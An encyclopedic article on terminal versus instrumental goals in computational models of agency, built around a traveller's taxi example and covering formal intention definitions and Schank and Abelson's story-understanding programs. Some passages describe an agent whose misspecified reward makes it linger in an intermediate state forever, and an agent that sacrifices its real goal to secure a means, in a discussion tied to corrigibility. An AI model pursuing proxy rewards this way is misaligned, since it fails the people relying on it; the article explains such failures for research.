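# Goals and plans in computational models of agency: when a stated goal is a plan for another goal

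## What it means for a stated goal to be a plan

A computational model of agency is a program or formal theory that represents what an agent wants, what it believes and what it does as a result. Such models appear in research on robots and planning software, in programs that interpret stories, and in the philosophy of action, and nearly all of them contain goals and plans. A goal is a state of affairs or an activity that an agent is set to bring about or maintain. A plan is a possibly incomplete arrangement of steps and subgoals by which an agent intends to reach a goal. Ordinary talk blurs this distinction because people often state as their goal something they want only as a means to something else.

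Take a traveller who stands on the kerb with a suitcase and says, "My goal is to get a taxi." She wants the taxi to reach the station, she wants to be at the station to catch the 11.05 train, and she wants the train because her cousin is getting married in another city at two o'clock. Her goals form a chain, in which each arrow means "serves":

get a taxi → reach the station → catch the train → attend the wedding

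### The terms, on the chain

Suppose an agent plans to take a taxi to the station to catch a train to a wedding. Getting the taxi is a subgoal, a goal that the agent adopts as a step in a plan for a higher goal, in this case reaching the station. A goal is higher only relative to another goal, so reaching the station is higher than getting the taxi but lower than catching the train. *Goals in a Formal Theory of Commonsense Psychology* (Hobbs and Gordon, 2010), a logical account of how people ordinarily reason about goals, treats the subgoal relation as transitive, so getting the taxi is also a subgoal of attending the wedding.

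A terminal goal is one the agent holds for its own sake. If the traveller wants to be there when her cousin marries, and for no further reason, attending the wedding is terminal. An instrumental goal is one the agent holds because she believes it serves another goal, such as taking the taxi, reaching the station or catching the train. Every subgoal is instrumental, but not every instrumental goal is a subgoal. For example, the traveller may want to keep some cash in her purse because cash is often useful, even though keeping it is not a step in any plan she has.

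A stated goal is a plan for another goal when the speaker holds it only because they believe it serves that other goal. Getting a taxi is a goal, since she will act for it, can tell whether she has achieved it, and has a small plan for it (walk to the corner, raise an arm). But when she states it, she is also reporting a decision about how to reach the station. She names only one step of that plan and leaves the other steps and their purpose unsaid.

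The word "only" matters because an agent can have several reasons for pursuing one goal. In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) describe a donor, Alice, who gives to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to get a tax deduction, but who would keep her money if giving achieved only one of these. If the traveller also enjoyed riding in taxis, the ride would be both a terminal and an instrumental goal, so it would not be only a plan for reaching the station.

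### Why the wording does not settle it

The same sentence could come from a visitor to London who has long wanted to ride in a black cab and does not much care where it goes. The ride is his terminal goal. If he asks for the station, it is only because the driver needs a destination, so reaching the station is a means to riding in the taxi. A goal that appears to be at the top of the chain can be ambiguous in the same way. "My goal is to attend the wedding" expresses a terminal goal when the bride's cousin says it and an instrumental one when the photographer does, if he is there for the fee.

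Everyday English often doesn't distinguish a goal from a plan for another goal. In *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) observes that a person who wants to save his sister's life and wants to give her penicillin uses the verb "want" for both, although he would fight to keep the penicillin away from her if he thought it would kill her. Technical terms are also used loosely. A wiki entry on the AI Alignment Forum notes that people sometimes call a value "terminal" merely because some instrumental goal serves it, even when that value itself serves something further.

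Asking for a reason helps, though the answer depends on how far up the chain of goals the speaker chooses to go. In *Why Do We Do What We Do?*, Galambos and Black sorted the reasons people give for actions in routine events into three kinds: the action makes a later action possible (enablement), it serves the main goal of the event, or it serves something outside the event. Asked why she got into the taxi, the traveller could say "so that the driver could set off", "to get to the station" or "because my cousin is getting married". All three answers are true, but only the last would let a listener predict what she would do if the wedding moved to another town, and the listener could not infer that reason from knowledge of taxi rides.

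The word "end" is also ambiguous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) notes that writers use it sometimes for an action, such as lighting a room, and sometimes for a state of affairs, such as the room's being lit. "Goal" covers both here, although programs often treat actions as tasks to carry out and states of affairs as conditions to check.

### Working backwards from a goal

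The traveller's chain is the product of means-end reasoning, which starts from a goal and works out what would bring it about. Her goal is to get to the wedding by two, and the 11.05 train would get her there. To board it she must be at the station, so being at the station becomes a subgoal. A taxi or a bus would take her there, and she picks the taxi. To get a taxi she must find one, and she can walk to the corner now. The reasoning stops there because walking to the corner is something she can simply do. It can also stop at a condition that already holds, such as having a ticket in her pocket. The philosopher John Pollock's *Goal Regression* describes human planning as generally of this form and traces the idea back at least to Aristotle.

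That reasoning depends on two relations, causing the goal and merely enabling it. The taxi ride causes her arrival at the station, whereas being on the platform only makes it possible to board. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also counts as means actions that partly constitute the end, as playing one measure is part of playing a sonata, and actions that stop something from preventing it. Sitting through the vows is part of attending the wedding, and setting an alarm clock the night before keeps her from missing it by oversleeping.

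Hobbs and Gordon turn the backward step into a rule, which they build up in stages. In the first version, an agent that has goal *e*₂ also has goal *e*₁ if *e*₁ causes *e*₂. This ignores what the agent knows. A traveller who has never heard of the bus will not adopt catching it as a goal, and one who is mistaken about where the train leaves from will set off for the wrong station. So they require the agent to *believe* that *e*₁ causes *e*₂, whether or not it does. They then add that wanting *e*₂ *causes* the agent to want *e*₁, which makes the dependence between the two goals part of the theory. The taxi ride causes the arrival, but the wish to arrive causes the wish for a taxi, so the goals are caused in the reverse order of the events. Finally, they let the rule have exceptions, because otherwise the traveller would have to adopt the taxi, the bus and the walk all together. Where several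 routes lead to the goal, they write, "the mystery of the agent's free choice intervenes". A parallel series of rules covers enablement.

An agent with unlimited computing power could do without subgoals. Yudkowsky sets out a bare decision rule in which each action *A* has an expected utility, the sum over all outcomes *O* of how good the outcome is times how probable the action makes it:

EU(*A*) = Σ U(*O*) · P(*O* | *A*)

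Suppose the sister's survival is worth 1 and her death 0. If she survives with probability 0.9 given penicillin and 0.3 without it, the two actions have expected utilities of 0.9 and 0.3, so the agent gives the penicillin. Outcomes have utility and actions have expected utility, but nothing in between has a value of its own. When a plan has many steps, each "action" must stand for a whole sequence of acts, and the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with the number of steps. Subgoals reduce the computation. If being at the station by eleven leads to catching the train however one got there, a planner can work out that part once and search separately for a way to the station. On this account, instrumental value is a computational shortcut, and the agent should discard it wherever the regularity behind it no longer holds.

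### What the distinction decides

Suppose the traveller delegates her trip to a program on her phone and tells it that her goal is to get a taxi. Whether the program stores the taxi as an end or as a means to a further goal makes no difference until something changes, such as taxis becoming scarce or the wedding being called off.

Suppose no taxi comes. A program that has stored only "get a taxi" can try another taxi firm, keep waiting, or report failure. A program that has stored the whole chain of goals can find that the taxi was for reaching the station, and look up the bus. Giving up the taxi is not irrational. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who intends to go to Alaska and believes he could get there by plane or by ship. He is not obviously incoherent if he refuses to fly, but the case would be different if he thought flying was the only way. If the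 traveller waits so long that she misses the 11.05, the program has to go further up the chain, to the wedding, and look for a later train or a hired car. In Aha, Cox and Muñoz-Avila's collection *Goal Reasoning* (2013), Bobrow, Brinn and colleagues describe a simulated driver that does something similar. After a patch of ice makes it miss a turn, it computes a new route to its destination instead of trying to complete the old one.

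If her cousin calls off the wedding, she has no reason to take the taxi or the train, even if both are running on time. In Yudkowsky's example, a man has put his car keys in his pocket to drive to a supermarket for chocolate when he hears on the radio that an earthquake has destroyed the shop's stock. He takes the keys out again, but he still wants chocolate, so he orders a chocolate pizza. Going to the supermarket no longer served his goal, so the steps toward getting there became pointless, while the goal itself remained and needed a new plan. A program needs a record of which goals serve which so that it can drop the pointless ones and keep the rest.

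It also needs to record whether the top goal in the chain serves a further goal. *The Counterplanning Process* (Carbonell, 1979), which describes a program that reasoned about conflicts between political actors, gives the example of a salesman who wants to become president of his company and ends up as vice-president. He misses his stated goal but gets some of the power, prestige and wealth he wanted from it. Similarly, if the traveller wanted to attend the wedding largely to see her relatives, and they decide to have lunch together anyway, she may still want to take the train.

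If a friend offers the traveller a lift to the station, she accepts and stops looking for a taxi, even though she could easily have found one. Ward and colleagues base their definition of intention on this sort of case. Roughly, an agent acts in order to cause an outcome if a guarantee that another action would also cause it would make that other action just as good. They apply the definition to a robot that must get coffee beans in order to make coffee, but could skip that step if the beans were certain to arrive anyway. The lift likewise makes the taxi unnecessary. The traveller then seems to have no reason to take the taxi, rather than a reason that the fare outweighs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a parallel case, in which a second drug would be superfluous to relieving a patient's pain. It observes that any drawback to giving the drug, however small, outweighs any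 reason to give it, which suggests that there was no reason at all. Similarly, even a free taxi would not tempt the traveller unless it were quicker or more comfortable. But the man who has always wanted to ride in a black cab should turn the lift down, so a program given only the sentence they both spoke cannot be right about both of them.

The lift also shows why a program should not measure success by the steps it has carried out. Hobbs and Gordon's earlier paper, *Encoding Knowledge of Commonsense Psychology* (2005), treats completing a plan and achieving its goal as independent. An agent can perform every action and still fail for reasons beyond its control, or its goal can be achieved before all the steps are done. The steps also need not all be the agent's own. A plan can rely on what the agent is able to do, what will happen anyway, or what another agent has committed to do. When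 the traveller accepts the lift, she relies on her friend's promise instead of her own ability to hail a cab.

Even when nothing goes wrong, the higher goal constrains how the agent may carry out a step. As Yudkowsky remarks, ripping off a car door with a steam shovel is a way of getting into the car, but nobody who wants to drive to the shop would do it. A program that treated the taxi as an end in itself might secure one by offering the driver all the money the traveller had set aside for her train ticket. She would then reach the station but be unable to buy the ticket.

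When the traveller takes the lift, she keeps her higher goal and changes her plan. A stronger, disputed claim is that agents never truly replace one goal with another, but only change their plan for some higher goal. If that is right, even a traveller who gives up the wedding to go hiking must have some higher goal that the hike now serves better. If no higher goal explained even one such change, the claim would be false.

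## Tests for telling an end from a means

To judge whether an agent has changed its goal or only its plan, an observer has to know which of its stated goals were already plans for other goals. The observer can test a stated goal by asking the agent why it has that goal, by offering another way to reach the higher goal, or by supposing the higher goal is already secure and seeing whether the agent drops the stated one. All three tests give the same result for the traveller and her taxi, but each fails in some cases.

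### The tests on the taxi

The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume imagined asking a man why he exercises. The man says he wants to stay healthy, and he wants that because sickness is painful, but he can give no reason for hating pain. Cox (2020), in *Constitutivism about Instrumental Desire and Introspective Belief*, reads the passage as relying on a simple definition: an instrumental desire is one that other desires, together with beliefs about means, rationally explain. The word "rationally" excludes mere causes. If an advertisement on a passing bus made the traveller think of taxis, it helps explain why she wants one, but it is not her purpose in taking one. A reason may also not be a goal. If the traveller says she wants to attend the wedding "because the bride is my cousin", she gives a reason but not something that attending would bring about, so the chain of goals ends at attending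 the wedding.

When asked what they are doing, people often name the goal of their action before anyone asks why they are doing it. In *Motivation to the Means* (2023), Finlay considers a man feeding coins into a vending machine, who is more likely to say he is "getting a drink" than "inserting coins".

The friend's lift gave the traveller another way to get where she was going, and she gave up the taxi without losing anything she wanted. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, describe a case where such an offer would be useful. An AI assistant sees Alice choose vegetables over ice cream, but can't tell from that choice whether she enjoys vegetables more or dislikes them and eats them for her health. Offering her a healthy ice cream would distinguish the two, since she would have a reason to switch only if she was eating the vegetables for her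 health.

A refusal is harder to interpret than an acceptance. *A logical analysis of instrumentality judgments* (van Berkel, Lyon and Pascucci, 2022) discusses someone who wants to open a parcel and could rip the cardboard, cut the tape with a knife or use scissors. All three will open it, but a knife may damage the contents, and a person who is clumsy with knives may do better with scissors. Someone who turns down the knife doesn't necessarily want to use scissors for its own sake. A refusal suggests that the original route is an end only if the routes match in everything else the agent cares about and the agent believes the new one works.

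For the guarantee test, suppose that the traveller spent the night in the station hotel, so she is already where the taxi would have taken her. If she no longer wants a taxi, she wanted it only to get there. The visitor who longs to ride in a black cab would still hail one. The test works because an event's instrumental value depends on what will follow it, while its terminal value does not, as Arbital's online reference entry *Terminal versus instrumental goals / values / preferences* explains. Guaranteeing that she is at the station removes the taxi's contribution to what follows but leaves the ride itself unchanged. The test also shows where a goal sits in the chain of means and ends. A traveller who is already at the station no longer wants the taxi but still wants the train, while one who is already in the wedding town wants neither.

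### Where the tests go wrong

Suppose the traveller needs the taxi and also enjoys taxi rides. The why question misses the enjoyment, because she can truthfully answer "to get to the station" and nothing prompts her to add that she likes the ride. The offer of a lift can reveal it. If the friend's car is as quick and cheap as the taxi and she is still slightly disappointed, she wanted the ride partly for its own sake. The guarantee reveals her enjoyment only if she likes the ride enough to pay the fare for pleasure alone. Otherwise she stays in the station hotel, just as someone indifferent to taxis would, so an observer who wants to detect a small liking has to make the ride free.

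A goal that serves two higher goals causes a different problem. Suppose the traveller wants the taxi both to reach the station and to make a private telephone call on the way, but does not care about taxis as such. She turns down the lift because her friend would overhear. If she were already at the station, she might still hire a taxi and sit in it to make the call. The other route and the guarantee then both wrongly suggest that the taxi is an end, because the observer provided for only one of her purposes. The why question works if the observer also asks "anything else?". For the other tests, the observer has to provide for both purposes at once, but nobody can be sure of having a complete list. An agent's refusal to give something up therefore never proves that it is an end, because a higher goal that the observer overlooked would explain the refusal equally well.

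Some agents cannot say why they want something. Yudkowsky remarks in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* that "Humans are experts at planning, not experts on planning". He observes that people rarely lose track of their own plans but become confused once they start talking about goals in the abstract. If a passenger insists on the front seat and can give no reason, the why question makes the seat look like an end, when he may simply not know what goal it serves. The other two tests don't need him to speak, but they do need a guess about the higher goal. An observer who suspects car sickness can give him a pill. If he then moves to the back, the guess was probably right, but if he still insists on the front, the seat may be an end or the guess may have been wrong.

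The guarantee test fails on a habit that has outlasted its purpose. Suppose the traveller began taking taxis to work when she injured her knee. The knee has healed, so she could now get to work without pain and without a taxi, but she still goes to the taxi rank every morning. The test would therefore classify the taxi as an end. The why question is little more reliable, because she may answer "my knee" out of the same habit. A colleague's offer to walk with her gives the right result if she accepts and misses nothing about the taxi. Another check is to point out that her knee has healed and then repeat the guarantee. If she gives up the taxi at once, it was a leftover means, but if she keeps taking it, the ride may have become something she wants for itself, as means sometimes do.

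### Intention as a comparison of policies

Ward and colleagues give the guarantee a mathematical form. They represent a decision problem as a graph in which arrows link the agent's decision, chance events and the agent's utility. A policy, π, is a rule for choosing an action given what the agent observes, and a setting is one way that all the chance factors could turn out. The agent follows π, and π′ is an alternative from a reference set of policies it could have followed instead. The agent intentionally causes an outcome if that outcome belongs to some set of outcomes *Y*, fixed in some settings *W*, for which

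E[utility under π] ≤ E[utility under π′, with *Y* fixed in *W* as π would have left it]

and no smaller choice of *Y* or *W* satisfies the inequality. The setting in question must also be one of those in which the outcome is fixed. The left side is what the agent expects from what it does. The right side is what it would expect from doing something else if the chosen outcomes came about anyway. When the right side is at least as large, those outcomes were the agent's reason for preferring π to π′. The requirement that nothing smaller will do keeps out by-products, such as the newsletter that Alice the charity donor receives after she gives.

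In this example, catching the 11.05 train is worth 10 to the traveller. In the same units, a taxi costs her 2, a bus 0.5, and staying at home nothing. Whether she catches the train depends on the traffic.

| Traffic (probability) | Taxi | Bus |
|---|---|---|
| Clear (0.5) | in time | in time |
| Heavy (0.4) | in time | late |
| Gridlock (0.1) | late | late |
| Expected utility | 0.9 × 10 − 2 = 7 | 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 = 4.5 |

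She takes the taxi. If her arrival were held fixed at what it would be by taxi, she would be on time in clear and heavy traffic whatever she took. The bus would then be worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.5 = 8.5, more than the taxi's 7, and she would take it instead. So she took the taxi in order to arrive on time.

The cases in which she intentionally causes her arrival depend on the reference policy. If the bus is the only alternative, fixing her arrival in heavy traffic is enough, because the bus would also have got her there in clear traffic. By the definition, she then intentionally causes her arrival only when the traffic is heavy. If the only alternative is staying at home, fixing her arrival in heavy traffic alone gives 4 and in clear traffic alone gives 5, both less than 7. Fixing it in both gives 9, so she intentionally causes her arrival in both. Ward and colleagues obtain a similar result for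 a program that recommends videos and earns reward when the user watches. It does not intentionally cause him to "watch" when he has fallen asleep with the app running, because that would have happened whatever it recommended.

The same example can be used to apply the formal test to mixed goals. If the ride itself is worth 1 to her, the taxi is worth 8 in total. With her arrival fixed, the bus is still worth 8.5, so arrival alone accounts for her choice. Under the test, she does not intend the pleasure of the ride, even though she would have kept the taxi had the fares been equal. If the ride is worth 3, the taxi is worth 10. Fixing her arrival raises the bus to 8.5 and fixing the pleasure raises it to 7.5. Only fixing both raises it above 10, to 11.5, so she intends both. When the alternative is the bus, she intends the pleasure of the ride only if it is worth more than the 1.5 difference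 in fares.

Sometimes the graph alone can rule out an intention. Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if a path of arrows runs from its decision through that outcome to its utility. In their example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. No arrow runs from the car to anything in Bob's utility, so he did not intend to destroy it. The converse result is only that, for any graph with such a path, *some* assignment of probabilities and utilities makes the outcome intended. Other assignments may not. Suppose taxis make the traveller sick, which lowers her utility by 1, and set aside any pleasure in the ride. A path now runs from her decision through the sickness to her utility, and her utility from taking the taxi is 6. If she were going to be sick on the bus as well, her utility from the bus would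 fall from 4.5 to 3.5. She would still choose the taxi, so she did not take it in order to be sick.

Her sickness also shows how intention differs from an instrumental control incentive, which Tom Everitt and colleagues had introduced earlier to formalise instrumental goals. There is such an incentive on a variable if, under every optimal policy, expected utility would change if that variable alone took the value it would have had under some other decision. If the traveller took the taxi but felt as well as she would have on the bus, her expected utility would rise from 6 to 7. So there is an incentive to control the sickness, though she does not intend it. The incentive depends on what optimal policies could gain or lose, whereas the intention depends on why the agent chose its actual policy. A traveller who stays in bed does not intend to reach the station, but the incentive to control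 whether she gets there remains. Both notions require the same path in the graph, which is why Ward and colleagues link their account of intention to instrumental goals.

Under this definition, what an agent intends depends on its own beliefs. In an example that Ward and colleagues take from the philosophical literature, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him, loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. Louis did not intend to kill the pedestrian, because he believed the pedestrian and his uncle were different people. Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural version of the definition, which can be used to infer what an agent intends from how it adapts when an observer fixes an outcome.

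Neither version by itself separates ends from means. On the definition, the traveller intends both to reach the station and to attend the wedding. To learn whether one serves the other, an observer must guarantee that she will attend the wedding whatever she does, then see whether she still tries to reach the station.

### Is wanting the means a separate state?

All of these tests assume that the traveller has a desire for a taxi, which she can keep or drop. In *Are There Extrinsic Desires?* (2004), the philosopher David Chan argues that there are no "extrinsic desires", his term for desires for something as a means. He treats a desire as an attitude towards a state of affairs under a description that makes it desirable, and he gives intention a separate role in practical reasoning. He argues that an extrinsic desire has no motivating role of its own, is not needed for any other role, and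 is not generated by reasoning. He thinks an intention better explains why the agent carries out the means. On this view, the traveller desires to attend the wedding, believes that the taxi will help, and intends to take it. Adding that she desires the taxi explains nothing further and blurs the difference between desire and intention.

Other philosophers have also tried to do without a separate desire for the means, but without replacing it with an intention. Smith (2004), in *Instrumental Desires, Instrumental Rationality*, holds that a desire for a means is "nothing over and above" a suitably related desire for the end and belief about means. Cox sets out a common argument for this view. If Jane wants to keep her health, believes that exercise will keep it, and is fully rational, then necessarily she wants to exercise. The best explanation of this necessity is supposed to be that her desire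 to exercise consists of those other states. Cox rejects the argument. If being fully rational already includes wanting the means to one's ends, then Jane must want to exercise to count as fully rational, whatever her desire consists of.

Finlay argues that anyone who desires an end is already motivated to bring it about, and so is motivated to do whatever they believe would achieve it. A thirsty man needs no extra desire to put coins in a drinks machine. This motivation need not show in a person's actions. Finlay describes Jason, who secretly desires his brother's wife and never acts on it. When Jason considers a job abroad, he may briefly count separation from her against it, and on Finlay's account that passing thought is itself an instance of the desire motivating him.

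One reply to Chan is that people want means they cannot intend. Suppose a rail strike threatens the 11.05. The traveller wants the two sides to settle, only so that she can get to the wedding, but she cannot intend a settlement because she has no control over it. Chan could answer that she merely desires to attend the wedding and believes that a settlement would help. But suppose she learns at breakfast that her cousin has moved the wedding to a hotel round the corner. At ten she hears on the radio that the talks are progressing, and she is pleased for a moment before she remembers that she no longer needs the train. In that moment she still seems to want the settlement, although she no longer believes it would help her get to the wedding and never intended to bring it about. A defender of Chan could insist that some trace of the old belief remained, but it seems simpler to say that the wish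 was a separate state, which she was slow to update.

Sinhababu (2012), in *The Desire-Belief Account of Intention Explains Everything*, raises a different objection, that an intention *is* a suitably situated desire, which may be instrumental or final. If so, the traveller's intention to take the taxi is itself a desire to take it. The dispute makes little difference to most of the tests, since both sides accept that the taxi matters to her because of the wedding. It makes more difference to the lapsed habit, which Chan would have to describe as an intention that persists after its purpose is gone.

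### Do instrumental goals carry extra constraints?

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Instrumental Goals Are a Different and Friendlier Kind of Thing than Terminal Goals*, argue that a means and an end with exactly the same content lead to different behaviour even before anything goes wrong. They imagine someone whose only terminal goal is to bake a chocolate cake. This baker does not care if the oven melts ten minutes after the cake is done. But the baker has no cocoa powder, so getting some is an instrumental goal. If the oven melts or the eggs break during the trip to the supermarket, there will be no cake. The goal of getting cocoa therefore comes with implicit constraints against making the other steps of the plan much harder.

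Wentworth and Lorell's second example is a restaurant where the chef cares only about its long-term success. Baking a cake for a customer is now itself instrumental. The chef does not know what customers will order tomorrow and so avoids using up ingredients or ruining tools that might be useful. Other chefs work there too, so the chef must put the eggs back where the others will look for them. Wentworth and Lorell derive from this constraints that favour acting predictably and letting others see what one is doing. They compare the result to corrigibility, roughly an AI system's disposition to accept correction and not obstruct the people who oversee it. They then suggest an AI system with only instrumental goals and no terminal ones.

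The same stated goal can lead to opposite choices, depending on whether it is an end or a means. Suppose the traveller can hail a taxi, with a 0.9 chance of getting one, or guarantee one by giving the driver the money for her train ticket. If getting a taxi is her only terminal goal and is worth 10, hailing is worth 9 and handing over the money is worth 10, so she hands it over. If she wants the taxi only to catch the train, which is worth 10, hailing is still worth 9 (assuming that any taxi gets her there in time), but handing over the money is worth nothing, since she could no longer buy her ticket. She therefore hails.

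Marklund and colleagues give an example in which the gap is larger. An agent waits in a common state with no reward, passes through an intermediate state with a reward of −1, reaches a goal with a large reward, and then returns to the common state. Suppose the goal's reward is 20 and the wait averages 100 turns. A full round then takes 102 turns and yields a total reward of 19, or about 0.19 a turn. Suppose also that the agent's reward function mistakenly assigns +1 to the intermediate state because it leads to the goal. Under that function, staying there forever yields 1 a turn, while completing the round yields only about 0.21. The agent therefore stays, and its true reward is −1 a turn. An agent that treated the intermediate state as a means would move on to the goal.

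It is less clear that the constraints arise because the goal is instrumental. Wentworth and Lorell compare an instrumental goal with a terminal goal that is the agent's *only* goal. If the traveller who wants a taxi for its own sake has a second terminal goal of keeping her savings, worth 3, then hailing is worth 9 + 3 = 12 and handing over the ticket money is worth 10, so she hails. She is restrained because she has something else to lose. An agent with an instrumental goal always has something else to lose, namely the higher goal, but an agent with several terminal goals is under the same sort of constraints.

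The constraints also reach no further than the higher goal requires. Wanting to bake a cake gives the baker a reason to protect the eggs, but no reason not to steal the cocoa, and Wentworth and Lorell grant that the chef might be willing to harm a taxi driver in another city. Openness in the kitchen also depends on the chefs sharing a terminal goal. A chef working for a rival restaurant might do better to hide the eggs. Wentworth and Lorell hope to extend the restraint to strangers through resources that almost everyone needs, such as clean plates, counter space and money. An agent that avoided depleting these would stay out of most people's way, whatever their goals. But the chef leaves plates for the others because their success serves the restaurant's, and an agent without a terminal goal would need some other reason to leave them. Wentworth and Lorell offer the idea as a direction for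 research and have yet to work out the exact form of an instrumental goal.

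## Schank and Abelson's account of goals and the plans that serve them

Readers usually work out without noticing which of a character's aims are steps towards something else, even though they cannot ask the character why he or she wants something, offer another way to get it, or guarantee the result and see what the character does next. In the 1970s the computer scientist Roger Schank and the psychologist Robert Abelson tried to set out what a program would need to know to do the same. They regarded making sense of what one hears, sees or is told as a serious problem for both people and machines. *Scripts, Plans, Goals, and Understanding* (1977), their main work on the subject, has separate chapters on plans, goals and themes.

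The problem is hard because stories leave most goals unstated. Suppose John picks up a menu. If he then swats a fly, he wanted something to hit it with. If he then finds his fork, he wanted the menu out of the way, and if he reads it, he probably wanted to order. These examples come from *Conceptual Dependency and Its Descendants* (Lytinen, 1992), a survey of research that grew out of Schank's early work. Lytinen describes a program called MEMORY, which drew every inference its rules allowed from each sentence, whatever the story was about. Sometimes inferences from two sentences happened to connect, and the program used them to explain the story. But it could not distinguish likely reasons for picking up a menu from unlikely ones, and the number of inferences grew very quickly.

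Schank and Abelson's first remedy was the script, a stored sequence of events for a familiar situation. With a restaurant script, the program SAM could assume that someone who ordered lobster also ate it. In *Using Knowledge to Understand*, Schank sketches such a script and includes an entry for its purpose: to get food so that hunger goes down and pleasure goes up. The whole visit is a means to those two goals.

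In *Plans*, a chapter of the 1977 book, Schank and Abelson grant that one could write a script for being stopped for speeding, but say that nobody could write one for every possible story. People also cope with situations they have never met. *Scripts, Plans and Knowledge* (Schank and Abelson, 1975) had already proposed scripts for mundane situations and plans for novel ones. To understand a novel situation, a program has to know what sorts of things people want and how they go about getting them.

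### The seven forms of goal

In 1977, Schank and Abelson sorted goals into seven forms, each with its own letter. The last column of the table gives each form's place in a chain of goals.

| Form | What the agent wants | Example | End or stage of a plan? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction (S) | To meet a need that keeps coming back | Eating when hungry | Usually an end |
| Enjoyment (E) | To do something for pleasure | Travelling | Usually an end |
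| Achievement (A) | To gain something the agent lacks | Acquiring a skill | Either |
| Preservation (P) | To keep something the agent has | Holding on to a job | Either |
| Crisis (C) | To save something from immediate danger | Getting a child out of a burning house | Either |
| Instrumental (I) | To complete a preparatory step | Putting on glasses to read a book | Stage |
| Delta (D) | To bring about a standard change of state | Finding out where a restaurant is | Stage |

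Lytinen lists three delta goals, where "delta" is the mathematical symbol for a change: coming to know a fact, getting to a place and gaining control of an object. They resemble instrumental goals, but each has a standard set of methods that works for many purposes. Preparation varies more with what one is preparing to use; for example, one may need glasses to read a book and oven gloves to handle a hot dish.

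In Schank and Abelson's scheme, the two people who asked for the same taxi have goals with different codes. The visitor who has always wanted to ride in a black cab has an enjoyment goal. The traveller on her way to the wedding has the delta goal of getting to the station, and the taxi is her method. A program that stored these codes could infer that only the traveller should accept a lift to the station instead.

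The letter is less informative for achievement and preservation goals, because it describes what the agent wants but not why. A man may want money to buy a house, or simply because he likes having money. In Carbonell's model of a conservative American's beliefs, the main goals of the United States are to contain communism and, "instrumentally", to have a strong national defence. Having a strong defence is an achievement or preservation goal, but in this model it is a means.

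Carbonell gives an exact way to tell achievement from preservation when a goal can be met to different degrees. Let *I* be the initial state, *D* the desired state and *R* the resulting state. An achievement goal has *I* < *D*, and a preservation goal usually has *I* = *D*. When Somalia invades Ethiopia to take the Ogaden region, Somalia has an achievement goal and Ethiopia a preservation goal concerning the same land. If the invaders end up with a border strip and a few villages, then *I* < *R* < *D* for Somalia, and *R* falls slightly short of *D* for Ethiopia. Both results count as partial success. If Somalia had taken the whole region, its achievement goal would then have become a preservation goal. The type of goal therefore depends partly on the agent's circumstances, even when what the agent wants stays the same.

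### From a theme to a list of methods

In one of Schank's stories, John wants to become chief supervisor at his plant and decides to get some arsenic. Most readers suspect murder at once, though the story mentions neither a victim nor a death. No one has a script for this situation, and Schank observes that readers would understand the story about as easily if John wanted to be king or president of the men's club. They must therefore be using more general knowledge, such as how people get power.

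A reader might reconstruct a chain of goals like the traveller's:

tell the chemist about rats → get control of arsenic → remove the present supervisor → become supervisor → have power

A theme explains why John has the goal at the top. Themes are lasting facts about a person, such as an ambition, an occupation or a marriage, that lead others to expect him to have certain goals. If John is ambitious, that is enough to explain why he wants power. His ambition, like the traveller's being the bride's cousin, is a reason for having a goal and not a further goal.

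Becoming supervisor is an achievement goal, but it is also a means, since John wants the post for its power. Getting control of the arsenic is a delta goal. Knowledge about delta goals is detailed enough for a program to use. Schank works it out for a simpler world of talking bears. To get food, a hungry bear with no regular supply of honey must find it, go to it and take it. If another animal controls the food, the bear must choose among seven methods, which Schank calls "planboxes": give the other animal a reason to hand it over, offer a favour, offer an object in exchange, steal, threaten, ask, or overpower.

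To pick a method, the program checks whether a true fact would give the owner a good reason to give the thing up, whether the thing is of little value, whether the owner wants something that the seeker could get or do, and whether the seeker is honest. An honest bear uses only reasons, bargains and requests, while a dishonest one may also steal, threaten or use "trick" versions of the honest methods. When John invents a problem with rats at the chemist's counter, he is using the trick version of giving a reason.

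Each method also has preconditions, and what John does when one isn't met depends on what kind it is. He must be near the chemist to speak to him. If he isn't, he can walk to the shop, which becomes another subgoal. The chemist must believe the story about the rats, and John may need a separate plan to convince him. If the chemist has no arsenic, John can't change that, so he has to drop the method and try another.

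None of the seven methods is specific to arsenic or honey. Schank notes that offering an object in exchange can serve the goal of control, of being liked, or of power, as when a politician buys votes. He also suggests that some ordinary verbs name both a method and the goal it serves, so that "rob" means to threaten in order to gain control. When John stops bargaining and starts threatening, he therefore changes his method but keeps the same delta goal.

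### Following the plan in PAM

Robert Wilensky's program PAM used knowledge of this kind to explain what characters did. In one of its stories a hungry woman, Willa, picks up the Michelin Guide and gets into her car. SAM could have connected these events only with a script about hungry people who consult restaurant guides and drive off. PAM instead combined facts that were also useful in other stories: eating satisfies hunger, going to a restaurant is one way to eat, the guide lists restaurants' locations, and driving is one way to get somewhere.

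Lytinen traces the inference about the guide through a general plan for using a thing *x*:

USE(*x*) = know where *x* is + get to *x* + gain control of *x* + prepare *x* or oneself + do the intended act

Willa's satisfaction goal is to end her hunger, and she chooses to do it by using a restaurant. To use a restaurant, she must know where one is, so knowing its location becomes a delta goal. She can find the location in the guide, but to use the guide she must have control of it, which is another delta goal that she achieves by picking it up. The same plan therefore applies to both the restaurant and the guide. Getting into the car is part of the plan's second step for the restaurant, which is getting to it.

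PAM counted an action as explained once it found a plan that contained the action and fitted the character's goals. An explanation could meet this standard and still be wrong. If Willa picked up the guide because she had promised to return it to a neighbour, PAM's explanation would fit her first two actions equally well. A program reading a finished text cannot test her goal by offering her food. It can only keep the explanation provisional and check it against later sentences, such as one in which she parks outside a restaurant.

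Wilensky also worked on stories in which goals compete. In one that Lytinen quotes, John wants to watch football, Mary wants to watch the Bolshoi ballet, and John fetches an old black-and-white television from the attic. Under Wilensky's rule, when people need the same reusable object at the same time and one of them tries to get another of that kind, the program should interpret the attempt as part of a plan to ease the competition. John settles for a worse television, but his goal of watching football, which either television would serve, is unchanged.

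### Goal trees and substitution in POLITICS

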